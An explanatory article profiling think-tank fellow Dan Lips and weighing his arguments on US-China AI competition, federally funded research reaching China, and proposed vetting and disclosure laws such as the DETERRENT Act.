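# Dan Lips on technology competition with China and AI as a national security issue

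## Who is Dan Lips, and why does he treat AI as a national security issue?

Dan Lips is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology policy think tank in Washington that was called Lincoln Network until 2023. He previously worked for the FBI and then for a Senate committee. Since 2020 he has written about the technological rivalry between the United States and China, mostly about taxpayer-funded American research that, he argues, ends up helping China's military and its work on artificial intelligence. He wants federal agencies to check more carefully whom they fund, universities to disclose more of their foreign income, and government bodies to stop using Chinese-made drones.

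Lips seldom writes mainly about AI. He discusses it as one of several technologies, along with semiconductors and hypersonic weapons, in which he thinks the United States should keep its lead and certainly should not fund China's progress.

Lips usually calls the problem research security, which means measures to keep foreign governments from exploiting research, especially research funded by the US government. Most of these measures are administrative, such as background checks on grant applicants and rules on declaring foreign money. Some writers use the term more broadly. Gannon (2025), in *Reconsidering Research Security*, includes investment in American scientists and laboratories, and contrasts this view with the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme from 2018 to 2022 that concentrated on theft. When Lips writes about universities and grants, he uses the term in its defensive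 sense, although he has also backed federal money for chip research.

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. For example, software that stops delivery drones from colliding could also steer a swarm of armed ones. Sargent testified to the House science committee that much federally funded research is in dual-use fields and is a target for China. Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or know-how to certain countries or users. They work better for chip-making machines than for scientific papers, which anyone can read once they are published. This helps explain why people who worry about universities talk about vetting and disclosure instead.

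### From the Senate to the think tank

Lips started out mainly in education policy, working for think tanks including the Heritage Foundation from 2000 to 2010, according to *Dan Lips*, his profile on the website of his employer, the Foundation for American Innovation. That may be why so much of his work on China concerns universities and the Department of Education. After the think tanks, he worked on cybersecurity and intelligence at the FBI. From 2011 to 2019 he was on the staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, for a time as the majority's director of homeland security policy.

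He spent part of that time with the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (PSI), the committee's investigative arm. In 2019 PSI published the reports on China and American research that Lips has cited ever since. His biographies list an inquiry he led into child marriage and the immigration system but not the China reports, so they don't show that he helped write those reports.

One of the laws he worked on modernised how federal agencies manage information security, and another authorised the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity programmes. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Rethinking the Future of US Cybersecurity After the Latest Data Breach* (2020), he described problems with Einstein, the department's system for detecting intrusions into federal networks. In January 2015 Lips and his colleagues warned, in a staff report for Senator Tom Coburn, that Einstein could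 detect only malware with a known "fingerprint". Congress still authorised the system that December, in a law that Lips worked on, but told the department to test and acquire better methods. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the department had not made the required progress. Two years later hackers got into federal agencies through SolarWinds software, using new code that Einstein apparently missed.

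Much of his later writing on research follows the same pattern, in which Congress or its auditors give a warning and years later the agencies have done little about it. He also has an auditor's dislike of new spending. In his 2021 *Testimony of Dan Lips to the US Senate*, he told senators considering a new cybersecurity grant programme that states had yet to spend $2.7 billion of the $5.3 billion in homeland security grants they had received since 2015, and that they should use that money first.

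Lips's job title varies between biographies, mostly because it has changed. His Lawfare author page, *Dan Lips*, lists him as Lincoln Network's vice president for national security and government oversight. The Federalist Society lists him as FAI's head of policy and a senior fellow, and the host of a November 2024 Federal News Network radio interview, *Why the U.S. has to get serious about security federally funded research*, introduced him in much the same way. FAI's own profile, which includes work from August 2025, gives only "senior fellow". That is the best evidence for his current post, and it suggests that he has stopped being head of policy since the interview.

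### His writing on China and technology

The record is small enough to list in full. It consists of reports, opinion articles, one piece of written testimony and one interview:

- December 2020: a report on state and local governments that had bought commercial technology which federal agencies had banned.
- December 17, 2020: *Answering the China Chip Challenge*, a report on semiconductor policy in both countries.
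- January 26, 2021: *The Biden Administration Must Answer China's Semiconductor Challenge*, a post on the think tank's blog.
- August 8, 2023: The National Interest's *Congress Should Restrict Federal Use of Chinese Drones*, with his colleague Lars Erik Schönander.
- January 30, 2024: Fox News' *Why is US funding research to help China win the AI arms race?*, an opinion article.
- May 2, 2024: *Foreign Influence in Higher Education*, written testimony to a House appropriations subcommittee.
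- October 18, 2024: the Foundation for American Innovation's *The U.S. Should Secure Federally Funded Research*, an essay.
- November 2024: the interview with Federal News Network.
- July 21, 2025: *Preparing American Students and Workers for the AI Workforce Transformation*, a paper with recommendations for the White House.
- July 31, 2025: *Securing American Innovation by Improving Research Security*, a paper for FAI.

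It is a safe inference that Lips wrote the October 2024 FAI essay. Tom Temin, the host of the radio interview, mentioned an essay by Lips that dealt with hypersonics, and the FAI essay covers both that topic and the congressional investigation the two men went on to discuss.

Only two of the ten items have AI in their titles. One is the July 2025 workforce paper. Judging by its title, it belongs with his older interest in schools and jobs, and nothing in the title marks it as a security argument. The National Security Institute at George Mason University keeps a list of his writing and press appearances, which ends with the research security paper, ten days after the workforce paper. His FAI profile includes, among its newest pieces, an August 2025 article in the Financial Times about government waste.

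### The "AI arms race"

The phrase comes from the Fox News article, in which Lips wrote about a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had received federal grants, moved to China in 2020 and was, in his words, contributing to "Beijing's efforts to win the AI arms race". The article doesn't define the race or compare American and Chinese systems. Lips takes it as given that the two countries are in such a race and that Washington must not help China, and he focuses on how agencies screen the people they fund. A short opinion piece has little room to defend that premise, but his argument relies on it, since without a contest it is less obvious why Chinese progress in AI would harm the United States.

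He had taken a similar position on chips three years earlier. In the January 2021 post, he wrote that China's drive for technological independence and superiority "poses a historic threat to global liberty". He pointed to the Chinese government's effort to dominate ten key industries, including semiconductors, and its commitment of more than $150 billion to chips alone. In his view, that government is totalitarian and exports what he calls digital authoritarianism, the use of technology to track citizens, limit what they can read and stifle dissent. If it gains the technological lead, he argued, people far outside China will be less free, so the United States should protect its advantage even at some economic cost.

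Lips named the libertarian Cato Institute as an opponent, since its experts have long opposed a national policy for the chip industry as wasteful. He conceded that subsidies and trade restrictions bring inefficiencies (his text has "efficiencies", evidently a slip), but argued that the gain to national security justifies them. The December 2020 report also argued that past federal spending on chip research had benefited both the economy and security. At a panel in January 2021, Lips also spoke of China's "sharp power", a term for the manipulation and pressure a state uses to shape opinion and policy abroad, according to a colleague's account, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Expert Advice for the Biden Administration's Approach to Semiconductor Policy* (2021).

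Lips offered strong evidence that Beijing wants technological independence. He quoted a 2016 speech in which Xi Jinping called others' control of core technology China's "greatest hidden danger". The remark shows a fear of dependence, but it is weaker evidence of a wish for superiority. For his claim about the export of digital authoritarianism, Lips relied on a July 2020 report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which helps his case because it shows that the other party shared the worry. However, he did not show that leadership in chips makes such exports possible. He also did not extend the argument to AI, although the step is short because software that recognises faces or censors posts is AI.

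Cabinet members talk about AI in the same way. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was second and trailing substantially. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, played clips of both remarks at the start of the podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI race*. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese and some months behind.

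A lead of some months on one measure does not show that both countries have the same goal, which is why Kyle Chan, a foreign policy fellow at Brookings, finds it hard to speak of a race. The podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, listed under Metacast, contrasts an American emphasis on artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can do most mental work as well as people can) with a Chinese emphasis on practical uses, efficiency and wide deployment, for instance to make up for a shortage of workers. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, Chivvis and Kahl (2025) ask what it would mean to beat China in AI. This criticism applies to Lips, who wrote of Beijing's efforts to "win" without saying what would be won.

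Other critics focus on who benefits from the idea of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea to AI companies. It opens with a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told the newly inaugurated President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *The A.I. Cold War* that the arms race now serves to boost the industry and shield military uses of AI from scrutiny. Thibaut (2025), in *The Need for Tech Regulation Beyond U.S.-China Rivalry*, notes that technology executives have used the rivalry to argue against regulation and antitrust measures.

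This criticism may be true of the companies, but a claim can be correct even if people profit from it. The charge also fits Lips badly, because in the Fox News article he asked for more government checks and no relief for AI firms. Alvin Wang Graylin's complaint in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race* fits him badly too. Graylin rejects the idea that America must develop AI as fast as possible because China will not slow down if America does. When Lips writes about research, he asks the government to stop funding China's work and does not tell anyone to build AI faster.

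That request does not depend on there being a race. Better guidance software gives China's army an advantage over other armies whether Chinese companies are pursuing superintelligence or automating warehouses. Even Thibaut, who objects to a policy focused "solely" on Chinese security risks, does not deny in making this objection that the risks exist. Lips did not mention a race when he made the case in the radio interview. He said that it "should be unacceptable to everyone" for American-funded research to support the Chinese military.

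This version is easier to defend than the one in the Fox News article, but it covers less. It justifies guarding research with a plausible military use, but has little bearing on the rest of AI or on Chinese students in American laboratories. Lips seems to accept this. When Temin asked him whether Chinese researchers at American institutions are properly vetted, he said he did not know, and added that academic exchange is "critical" and among the best ways the country has had to spread its values. This version does require him to show that American money reaches research that serves the Chinese military.

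## Why does he say that US research money helps China?

Lips focused his January 2024 article for Fox News on the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) computer scientist who moved to China in 2020. Federal agencies had put about $30 million into his research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), one of those agencies, did not learn that he was collaborating with Beijing until after it had awarded the money.

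Lips then extends the argument from this case to the whole system. In 2019, he writes, a bipartisan PSI report described how the Chinese government had drawn on federally funded research for about 20 years while the funding agencies and the national security community did little to stop it. Five years later, GAO found that the databases agencies use to screen applicants still lacked basic information. Lips concludes that the vetting of research "is broken" and that this puts at risk the $200 billion Washington spent on research and development in the previous year. That figure is the entire federal research budget, all of which Lips wants to protect, but nobody has shown that China can reach more than a fraction of it.

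The PSI report covered talent recruitment plans, Chinese state programmes such as Thousand Talents that pay researchers abroad to bring knowledge to China. Lips uses it for the history and does not cite any counts from it. Members of these plans often have to share sensitive research and lead projects in China while keeping their posts abroad, according to *CCP on the Quad* (2024), a report by the Republican staff of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and a second House committee. China says that it recruited more than 60,000 experts from overseas between 2008 and 2016.

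### The case of Song-Chun Zhu

The scientist, whom Lips doesn't name, is Song-Chun Zhu. The $30 million figure comes from a Newsweek investigation, Tatlow's *How the U.S. Funded China's AI Ambitions* (2023). Newsweek also found that the Office of Naval Research gave $1.2 million in 2021, the year after Zhu left, to a project he had once led. In January 2024 the Republican chairs of two House committees asked UCLA, NSF and the Pentagon for documents about the grants (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024).

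NSF told Newsweek that it learned of the risks "near the end range" of Zhu's funding. The Pentagon replied that the grants involved many researchers and that international collaboration has benefits (McKenzie 2024, *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist*). UCLA later told the House investigators that Zhu had received no outside research money through the university since November 2020, when he went on unpaid leave. So the 2021 Navy money seems to have gone to colleagues who continued the project.

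Zhu's earlier career supports Lips's argument better than the Navy grants do. House staff, who call him only "Researcher 2", trace his work with China back to 2004, when he founded an institute near Wuhan, two years after he came to UCLA. In 2008 the institute began a project under a state programme that the staff describe as military. Zhu joined a talent recruitment plan in 2010. In 2017 he founded a start-up in Los Angeles, drawing on work from an NSF grant of about half a million dollars. The company had its headquarters in China by the following year, and it raised more than $60 million from Chinese state-owned companies. After his move he took university posts in Beijing, one at an institution on an American blacklist, and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. More than 30 top scientists with American or British training have joined it, many from his UCLA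 group or from US government programmes.

Zhu therefore had ties to China for most of his time at UCLA, and NSF apparently noticed very late. That supports Lips's complaint about screening, but better screening might not have changed the outcome. Congress began to worry about talent plans only in 2019, and its ban on funding members of "malign" plans was not due to start until August 2024, as McKenzie notes. Before then, an official who knew about Zhu's ties to Wuhan could still have approved the grants. House staff blame a "lack of legal guardrails", which is a separate problem from poor screening.

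It is also hard to say what China gained from the $30 million. The sum covers three decades, and the staff do not separate the early grants from those Zhu won after 2004. His Pentagon-funded work included robots for intelligence and surveillance, so the military worry is reasonable. But Zhu now argues that China should rely less on the large language models that American companies favour and should work on systems that learn from little data, according to a summary of his views in *Song-Chun Zhu*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Chinese models that compete with American ones are large language models, so what Zhu took back to China was probably not their main source.

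Zhu also did not need federal grants to be worth recruiting. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* describes his return as "not atypical" and compares it with that of Harry Shum, a Microsoft executive who left for Tsinghua University in 2020. Grant officers could not have vetted Shum. American scrutiny may also have helped push Zhu to leave. It had made collaboration and funding harder for him, according to NDTV's *Leading AI Expert Song-Chun Zhu Relocates To China Amid US-China Tech Rivalry*, which summarizes a profile in The Guardian.

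### Counting joint papers

In November 2024, Lips told Federal News Network that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had funded more than 8,000 papers written jointly with researchers linked to the Chinese Communist Party or the Chinese state. The number comes from *CCP on the Quad*, published that September.

For that report, House staff looked for papers from 2014 to 2024 that acknowledged Pentagon or intelligence funding and had at least one author at a Chinese institution, usually a university. They found 8,829 with Pentagon support and another 185 with intelligence support. More than 2,000 of the Pentagon papers had an author from China's defence research and industrial base, which includes weapons makers, military universities and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with long, close ties to the arms industry. In similar searches, they found more than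 30,000 papers with NSF support and more than 70,000 with support from the US government as a whole.

To be included in this count, an author only had to work at a Chinese institution, which is a weaker link to the Party than Lips's wording suggests. A grant acknowledgement shows that at least one author had American support, but not that any of the money reached China or that the grant paid for most of the work.

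The staff sorted the Pentagon-funded papers into sixteen fields. The largest were advanced materials, with 2,194 papers, and biology and biotechnology, with 1,759. AI and autonomy had 695, about 8 percent, and hypersonics had 17. The staff conclude that the "vast majority" of the papers are advanced research in dual-use, critical or emerging technologies. But the sixteen fields add up to 8,829, the total number of papers, so the scheme had no category for papers without strategic value. It therefore doesn't help in judging how much of the research is dangerous.

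That requires reading the papers, and the staff analysed only a small sample. The sample included worrying work on high-performance explosives, radar detection of fast targets, tracking of underwater targets and networks for coordinated drones. The staff also cite a Naval Criminal Investigative Service study of grants from three military research offices between 2019 and 2024. In about half of some 5,000 papers with Chinese collaborators, the collaborators belonged to China's defence base, and 85 collaborations were with the country's main nuclear weapons complex.

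House Republicans published a new count after Lips gave the interview. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, identified more than 1,400 papers from Pentagon-funded projects with Chinese partners. About 800 of them involved Chinese defence entities, according to the committee's announcement, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025). The committee put the funding at more than $2.5 billion, which is apparently the value of the American projects, not a sum that went to China. The investigation covered about two years, according to The Independent's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* (2025). In 2024, staff had projected a little over 500 papers for that year, down from a peak in 2018. If the two searches are comparable, the decline has stopped.

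Six days after that announcement, two House committees published a report on joint institutes that covered more than 100 partnerships between American universities and Chinese institutions. Almost all the Chinese partners had direct ties to the defence industry or defence agencies, according to NTD's *Lawmakers Flag 100-Plus Cases of US Universities Funding CCP Research* (2025). A report on Harvard's ties to Chinese entities followed in August 2026, as the committee announced in *Select Committee Investigation* (2026).

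Groups outside Congress have made narrower counts, which are more useful here because a weapons laboratory is a more worrying partner than an ordinary university. The Center for Research Security and Integrity (2026) found nearly 1,800 papers that Americans wrote with Chinese defence laboratories between January 2019 and July 2025. It put the federal money involved at nearly $1 billion, according to Li's *Chinese Defense Labs Exploit Nearly $1 Billion in US Research Funds* (2026). On AI, Strategy Risks examined papers that two state-backed Chinese laboratories, which it ties to the surveillance system, wrote with leading Western universities. The papers repeatedly acknowledged American and British government funding, according to *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), published by the Human Rights Foundation, which sponsored the study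 and campaigns on the subject.

### The centres in Shenzhen

In the radio interview, Lips mainly described China gaining access to American research through collaboration, though he also spoke of China "stealing" from it. When Temin suggested that China gets access by contributing to the work, without having to break in, Lips agreed: "It's a partnership essentially". His examples, both from the House report, were two research centres in China, one with the University of California, Berkeley, and one with Georgia Tech.

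Berkeley, Tsinghua University and the city of Shenzhen agreed in 2015 to set up the Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute. The city committed at least $220 million to it, and the Chinese side held seven of the eleven seats on its board. House staff found fourteen Berkeley professors who taught there while working on federal grants worth more than $18.5 million in total. The institute's researchers wrote roughly 300 papers with the Seven Sons. The institute also signed a $19 million agreement with a subsidiary of Tongfang, a supplier to the Chinese military. The agreement gave the company priority in turning the institute's inventions into products.

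Georgia Tech's partner was Tianjin University, which the Commerce Department put on its export blacklist, the Entity List, in 2020. Nine prominent Georgia Tech professors who taught at the Shenzhen campus managed more than 140 federal grants over the years, and at least 65 of them were active while the professors taught there. One lectured on signal processing, which both mobile phones and radar use, while finishing research on it for the Air Force. Georgia Tech decided to end the partnership during the House investigation, and Berkeley told the committees it had begun to give up its share of the other institute.

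This is good evidence that the same people worked for both sides on the same subjects, but weaker evidence of what they passed on. Students can learn signal processing in many countries, and House staff do not identify a result from an Air Force grant that reached a Chinese weapon through that classroom. The Tongfang agreement is more troubling because it gave a military supplier a prior claim on new inventions, a right it could not get by reading published research.

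### What China gains beyond the published paper

Most of the research in these counts is public. Chinese engineers can read an American paper whether or not a Chinese colleague helped write it, and a 1985 directive leaves such "fundamental research" open unless the government classifies it. William Hannas, an analyst at CSET, told Newsweek that "we don't embargo basic science in any field", though he also said China takes what it needs from abroad to fill gaps in its own research. Lips's figure of 8,000 would matter little if China gained nothing from a joint paper except the paper itself.

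House staff reply that a project also produces practical know-how that never gets published. Their clearest example is a Georgia Tech physicist who received more than $5 million in federal money for work on graphene, a form of carbon that might replace silicon in some chips. In 2015 he and a former colleague began setting up a laboratory at Tianjin University. In 2024 their team produced the first working graphene semiconductor, and according to their paper, most of the work took place in Tianjin. Anyone could read about the result, but Tianjin also had the laboratory and people who knew how to repeat the work. In another case, a Berkeley professor who had held a Pentagon fellowship for laser research founded a company in China in 2018 to sell the same kind of laser.

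Partners may also see results early. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei secretly funded a research prize run by Optica, an American professional society, and helped choose the winners, which let it see new projects before others could. Because the prize money came from Huawei, the case is an example of early access but doesn't show that federal grants paid for it.

The graphene and laser cases depend on someone who spent years in a senior post in China. A shared byline can reflect that kind of relationship or a few weeks of correspondence about data, so counting papers shows where know-how might have moved but not how often it did. Know-how can also flow to the American author. House staff argue that China "wins twice" because it restricts what foreigners can see. They cite a survey in which 26 percent of foreign scholars working there had been refused access to archives, though archives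 matter much more to historians than to laser physicists.

Cole Donovan (2026), who worked on research security at the White House science office, writes in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* that a link between espionage and concealing ties to China has proved difficult to establish in court. He says this has left much of the research community resistant to change, and he accepts that there are few known examples of harm from the unauthorised disclosure of early-stage research. The best-known defendant, the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, was convicted of lying to federal agents and of tax offences, not of espionage.

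Lips could fairly reply, though he did not in the interview, that if research usually reaches China through open partnerships, most of what worries him is legal and would produce few espionage convictions. House staff point out that an American university may do fundamental research with a blacklisted Chinese one even where the law forbids sending it the resulting technology. Without trials, however, the evidence of harm has to come from tracing particular research into particular weapons, and that evidence is thin. In the most alarming case, a scientist with at least $7.8 million in NSF grants led a Chinese team that made a new form of nitrogen. House staff state without qualification that his work with Chinese institutions "has critically advanced China's nuclear weapons program". But they rely on Chinese media for the claim that the material could lead to a new generation of nuclear weapons,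 and they write only that his work has "likely" improved the weapons complex's ability to make advanced materials.

Donovan also argues that research cannot be both open to the world and out of China's reach. The House staff's argument about know-how avoids this problem, because a government can leave papers open and still object to a joint laboratory. But the argument also applies to students, which makes it difficult for Lips. Someone who spends five years on a doctorate in an American laboratory learns far more unpublished know-how than the co-author of one paper does. The House committee follows that logic in *From PhD to PLA*, which objects to American taxpayers funding doctoral places for Chinese nationals. Lips, however, told Temin that it is "valuable" for American universities to welcome students from around the world. He would object to foreign money and influence over research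 programmes, especially where national security is at stake. That would still let know-how reach China through students, which is probably how most of it travels.

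## What would he change in how research is funded and disclosed?

Lips wants the government to vet recipients of research funding more carefully and to find out how much foreign money American colleges receive. He explained this position in 2024 in the January article for Fox News, the October essay and the November radio interview. He returned to the subject in *Securing American Innovation by Improving Research Security* (July 31, 2025), which may revise or extend his proposals.

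In 2024 he asked for five things:

- In the interview, he said agencies should screen applicants better and share information with one another about whom they fund.
- In the Fox News article, he called on Congress to make all agencies, including the intelligence agencies, share what they know about foreign threats to research.
- In both the article and the essay, he urged the White House to carry out a GAO recommendation on information sharing.
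- In the essay, he asked the Department of Education to enforce the existing law on foreign gifts to colleges and to publish the data in a usable form.
- In the article, he backed the DETERRENT Act, a bill that would make colleges disclose more, and he discussed it again in the essay and the interview.

### Vetting applicants

Lips bases his argument about vetting on GAO's *Research Security* (2024), published less than three weeks before his Fox News article. Congress had asked GAO to find out whether federal research money was going to "foreign entities of concern", a legal category that includes terrorist organisations and bodies controlled by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran.

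GAO had trouble telling whether federal money had gone to people or groups on government lists. An auditor has to match the names on those lists against the recipients on USAspending.gov, the public record of federal awards. Matches are hard to confirm because listed terrorist groups often hide their addresses, and even when the government knows a listed person's date of birth, USAspending has no field for it. Agencies collect other details from applicants, such as phone numbers, but do not pass all of them on to the site.

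Lips gets part of this wrong. He wrote that, according to the Treasury Department, "applicants" lacked addresses and dates of birth, which let them conceal their identity, but GAO was saying that entries on the terrorist list lacked those details. He also told Federal News Network that agencies "weren't vetting the people" they fund, but GAO found that agencies generally have to check applicants against a federal exclusions list, which covers terrorist organisations and people under sanctions.

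The weakness GAO found was that agencies struggle to work out whether a foreign government owns, controls or influences an applicant. Officials at two agencies said they used analytical tools for this, but agencies did not share such work. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which coordinates science policy across the government, had left the matter out of its recent guidance and handled it case by case.

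This gap is real but narrower than Lips suggests. GAO looked at awards to foreign organisations and individuals, which came to about $1.4 billion in fiscal year 2020, less than 1 percent of the $200 billion a year that Lips describes as at risk. Song-Chun Zhu's grants went through UCLA, so a check on foreign ownership would not have flagged them. NSF needed to know about a professor's other jobs, which is a different problem. The government's main policy on that problem is a presidential memorandum, NSPM-33. Donovan, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, says its designers were concerned with researchers who conceal ties to an adversary's military.

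GAO made one recommendation, that OSTP help agencies share information on how to identify foreign ownership, control or influence. OSTP agreed. Lips made this sound stronger in his essay, writing that GAO wanted the White House to "mandate" better sharing and vetting, but he was right that nobody had acted on it. In May 2025 OSTP told GAO that it knew of no steps the previous administration had taken. OSTP also had no timetable for its contribution to the national security strategy, which GAO saw as one way to start the sharing. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in April 2026. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) reports that the White House issued a science and technology strategy that August calling for new ways to protect research. The strategy may give OSTP an opportunity to act.

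Individual agencies have moved faster. Officials from NSF, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health describe risk-based reviews and wider disclosure requirements in GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*. In December 2025, agency officials told the House science committee that the Trump administration's cuts had not delayed this work (McKenzie, *Agencies Report on Research Security Progress*, 2025). Lips's general complaint about lax screening is therefore weaker than it was in 2024, but his complaint that agencies don't share information still stands, because no single agency can fix that.

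His model for Congress is the legislation that was passed after the 2001 terrorist attacks and required intelligence agencies to share what they knew. The precedent is useful because a grant officer at NSF has little chance of learning about an institute near Wuhan without help. But a terrorist watch list gives an official a fairly clear answer. When a professor has legal ties to China, as in Zhu's case, the official also needs a rule for what to do next, and Lips does not suggest one in any of the three texts.

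### Foreign money and Section 117

Section 117 of the Higher Education Act, which dates from the 1980s, requires colleges to tell the Department of Education about foreign gifts and contracts that total $250,000 or more from one source in a calendar year. In 2019 PSI found that colleges had failed to report payments from China and that the department had not enforced the law. Lips wrote in his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that the first Trump administration then stepped up enforcement and uncovered more than $6 billion in unreported money.

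Lips told Temin that some of this money is "benign" and helps with exchanges, while some is "pernicious", and that the public needs to see the payments to know what is happening. When he wrote the essay in October 2024, the department had last posted its data in February, in a form he thought ordinary readers could not easily use. FAI had built a simple dashboard to show what a better site might look like, and the House Appropriations Committee had urged the department to improve its website.

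The second Trump administration has since done much of this without a new law. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, reports in its *DETERRENT Act National Security Fact Sheet* (2026) that President Trump signed an order on foreign influence at universities in April 2025 and that the department opened a public database of foreign funding in January 2026. By July 2026, reporters could use records to show that universities had taken millions of dollars from entities on American watch lists, and the State Department was cracking down, according to CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities*. Lips had roughly this use in mind for such data.

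### What the DETERRENT Act would change

The DETERRENT Act would cut Section 117's reporting threshold from $250,000 to $50,000. Suppose a university's only deal with a foreign partner in a year is a $100,000 research contract. Section 117 doesn't require the university to report it, whether the partner is in Britain or China. The DETERRENT Act would require a report in either case.

A contract with a Chinese state university would face much stricter terms. Colleges would have to report gifts of any value from "countries of concern", such as China and Russia, according to the summary of the Senate bill in The Lobby News' *DETERRENT Act*. Under the House version, contracts with those countries would need a one-year waiver, according to PolicySoup's *DETERRENT Act*. The university would therefore have to persuade the Department of Education to allow the $100,000 contract before signing it.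 The bill would also make colleges appoint compliance officers and let federal agencies see unredacted reports.

The $50,000 figure, which Lips quotes in both the essay and the interview, therefore matters mainly for money from friendly countries. The bill effectively bans contracts with China, with exceptions. Lips mentioned "new restrictions" on countries of concern in his essay, but he presented the bill to Temin as a way to improve transparency.

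A lower threshold also does little about colleges that ignore the present one. During the House debate in March 2025, a supporter cited nearly $40 million in unreported Chinese research contracts at two universities, according to the Congressional Record (2025). The universities were apparently Berkeley and Georgia Tech. If they broke the law by not reporting the contracts, the law already covered those contracts. The case therefore supports enforcing Section 117, which Lips also wants, more than it supports rewriting it.

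The House first passed the bill in December 2023, but the Senate never took it up. Lips predicted in October 2024 that the bill would probably fail unless Congress attached it to must-pass legislation, such as the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. It did fail, and the House passed a new version in 2025, as the House Republican Conference announced. That version went to the Senate's education committee, which has not sent it to the floor.

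Its supporters then took the route Lips had described. In June 2026 the Republican Michael Baumgartner, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and others proposed adding the bill to the NDAA for fiscal year 2027, according to *Washington Update*, NAICU's newsletter for private colleges. The House passed its NDAA in July on a mainly party-line vote, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). By mid-October the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). ASA, a trade association, expected no vote on a compromise until after the November elections (*FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The final NDAA is probably the bill's best remaining chance of passing in this Congress.

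### The SAFE Research Act

A different bill would give officials a rule for what to do with the information. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, proposed the SAFE Research Act as an addition to the previous year's NDAA. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025) would have barred federal research agencies from funding researchers who had ties to a "hostile foreign entity", or whose collaborators did. The ban would have lasted for five years after a researcher cut the tie, but anyone who did so within 90 days of the law's passage would have escaped it, Zhang (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics. Collaboration would have included joint research agreements, study abroad and even taking part in conferences, according to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025).

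The House included the act in its version of the NDAA. In October 2025 the presidents of the Association of American Universities and the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities asked Congress to strike it. They wrote that it would set back American research and break with the committees' "balanced" record on research security. Congress left it out of the final law that December.

Moolenaar tried again in June 2026 with an amendment that would set government-wide guidelines for checking whether foreign adversaries are involved in research, including through co-authorship and shared laboratories. It mirrors his Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, and a bill of the same name has been in the Senate since May. The Pentagon has meanwhile acted on its own authority. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reported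 in October that the Pentagon had ordered 30 universities to review their ties with foreign institutions or risk losing federal money, and that some had cut ties to comply.

Lips appears to have taken no public position on the SAFE Research Act. His 2024 texts predate it, and his July 2025 paper came out about a month before Moolenaar drafted the amendment. It is hard to guess whether he would support it. His complaint about 8,000 joint papers suggests he might, because screening applicants reveals little about their future co-authors. But he also values academic exchange, and a rule that counts conferences as collaboration would discourage much of it.

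### Objections to tighter rules

Universities say they already do much of what Lips wants. According to AAU (2025), they have set up working groups on research security and appointed chief research security officers. AAU opposes the DETERRENT Act, saying it would "significantly impede productive research collaborations". In a companion summary, AAU says universities have updated their conflict-of-interest rules, meet regularly with local FBI offices and have improved their Section 117 reporting. Lips's best reply is the $6 billion that colleges disclosed only once the government started checking. That is a good reason to keep checking but a weaker one to demand many more reports, since a college that leaves out large contracts can leave out small ones too.

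More reports also take up time. Lips's own think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, complained of "bureaucratic expansion consuming researcher time and budgets" when it announced its science policy programme in *FAI Launches Science Policy Program to Revitalize American Scientific Leadership*. Lips does not estimate what the DETERRENT Act would cost colleges, which is surprising because he writes so much about government waste.

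Other critics think the emphasis on protection is wrong. Gannon, who counts investment as part of research security, traces American leadership in research to large government spending that began in the Second World War. Lips could accept this, since he has backed federal spending on chip research and vetting costs little next to the research budget. Protecting research and investing in it conflict when rules drive good scientists away. The White House's August 2026 strategy promises to recruit "top-tier global talent" for national security research, yet in September 2025 President Trump had moved to restrict H-1B visas, which many foreign scientists use. Lips asks for no visa limits in his 2024 texts, so the objection counts more against the SAFE Research Act than against him.

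A third group doubts that the government can do the job well. CSET argues that federal officials lack the authority, information and trust they need, and that conditions on grants have little effect on the roughly 75 percent of American research that the federal government doesn't fund. Lips can answer the objection about authority, because he is concerned with taxpayers' money and the government may attach conditions to its own grants. His proposals on sharing would also help officials get the information they lack.

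Lips says less about maintaining scientists' trust. Donovan writes that China has used failed American prosecutions to divide the government from Asian American and academic communities. In January 2026 GAO reported concerns that research security reviews unfairly target scientists of Chinese or Asian descent, and found that no agency had assessed the potential for discrimination in its own process. GAO identified five safeguards and recommended that agencies assess how they use them. Lips relies on GAO to argue that vetting is too weak, but he proposes no such safeguards in the article, the essay or the interview. The omission could weaken vetting, because scientists who know Chinese institutions well are among the people best able to tell an agency which partnerships are harmless.

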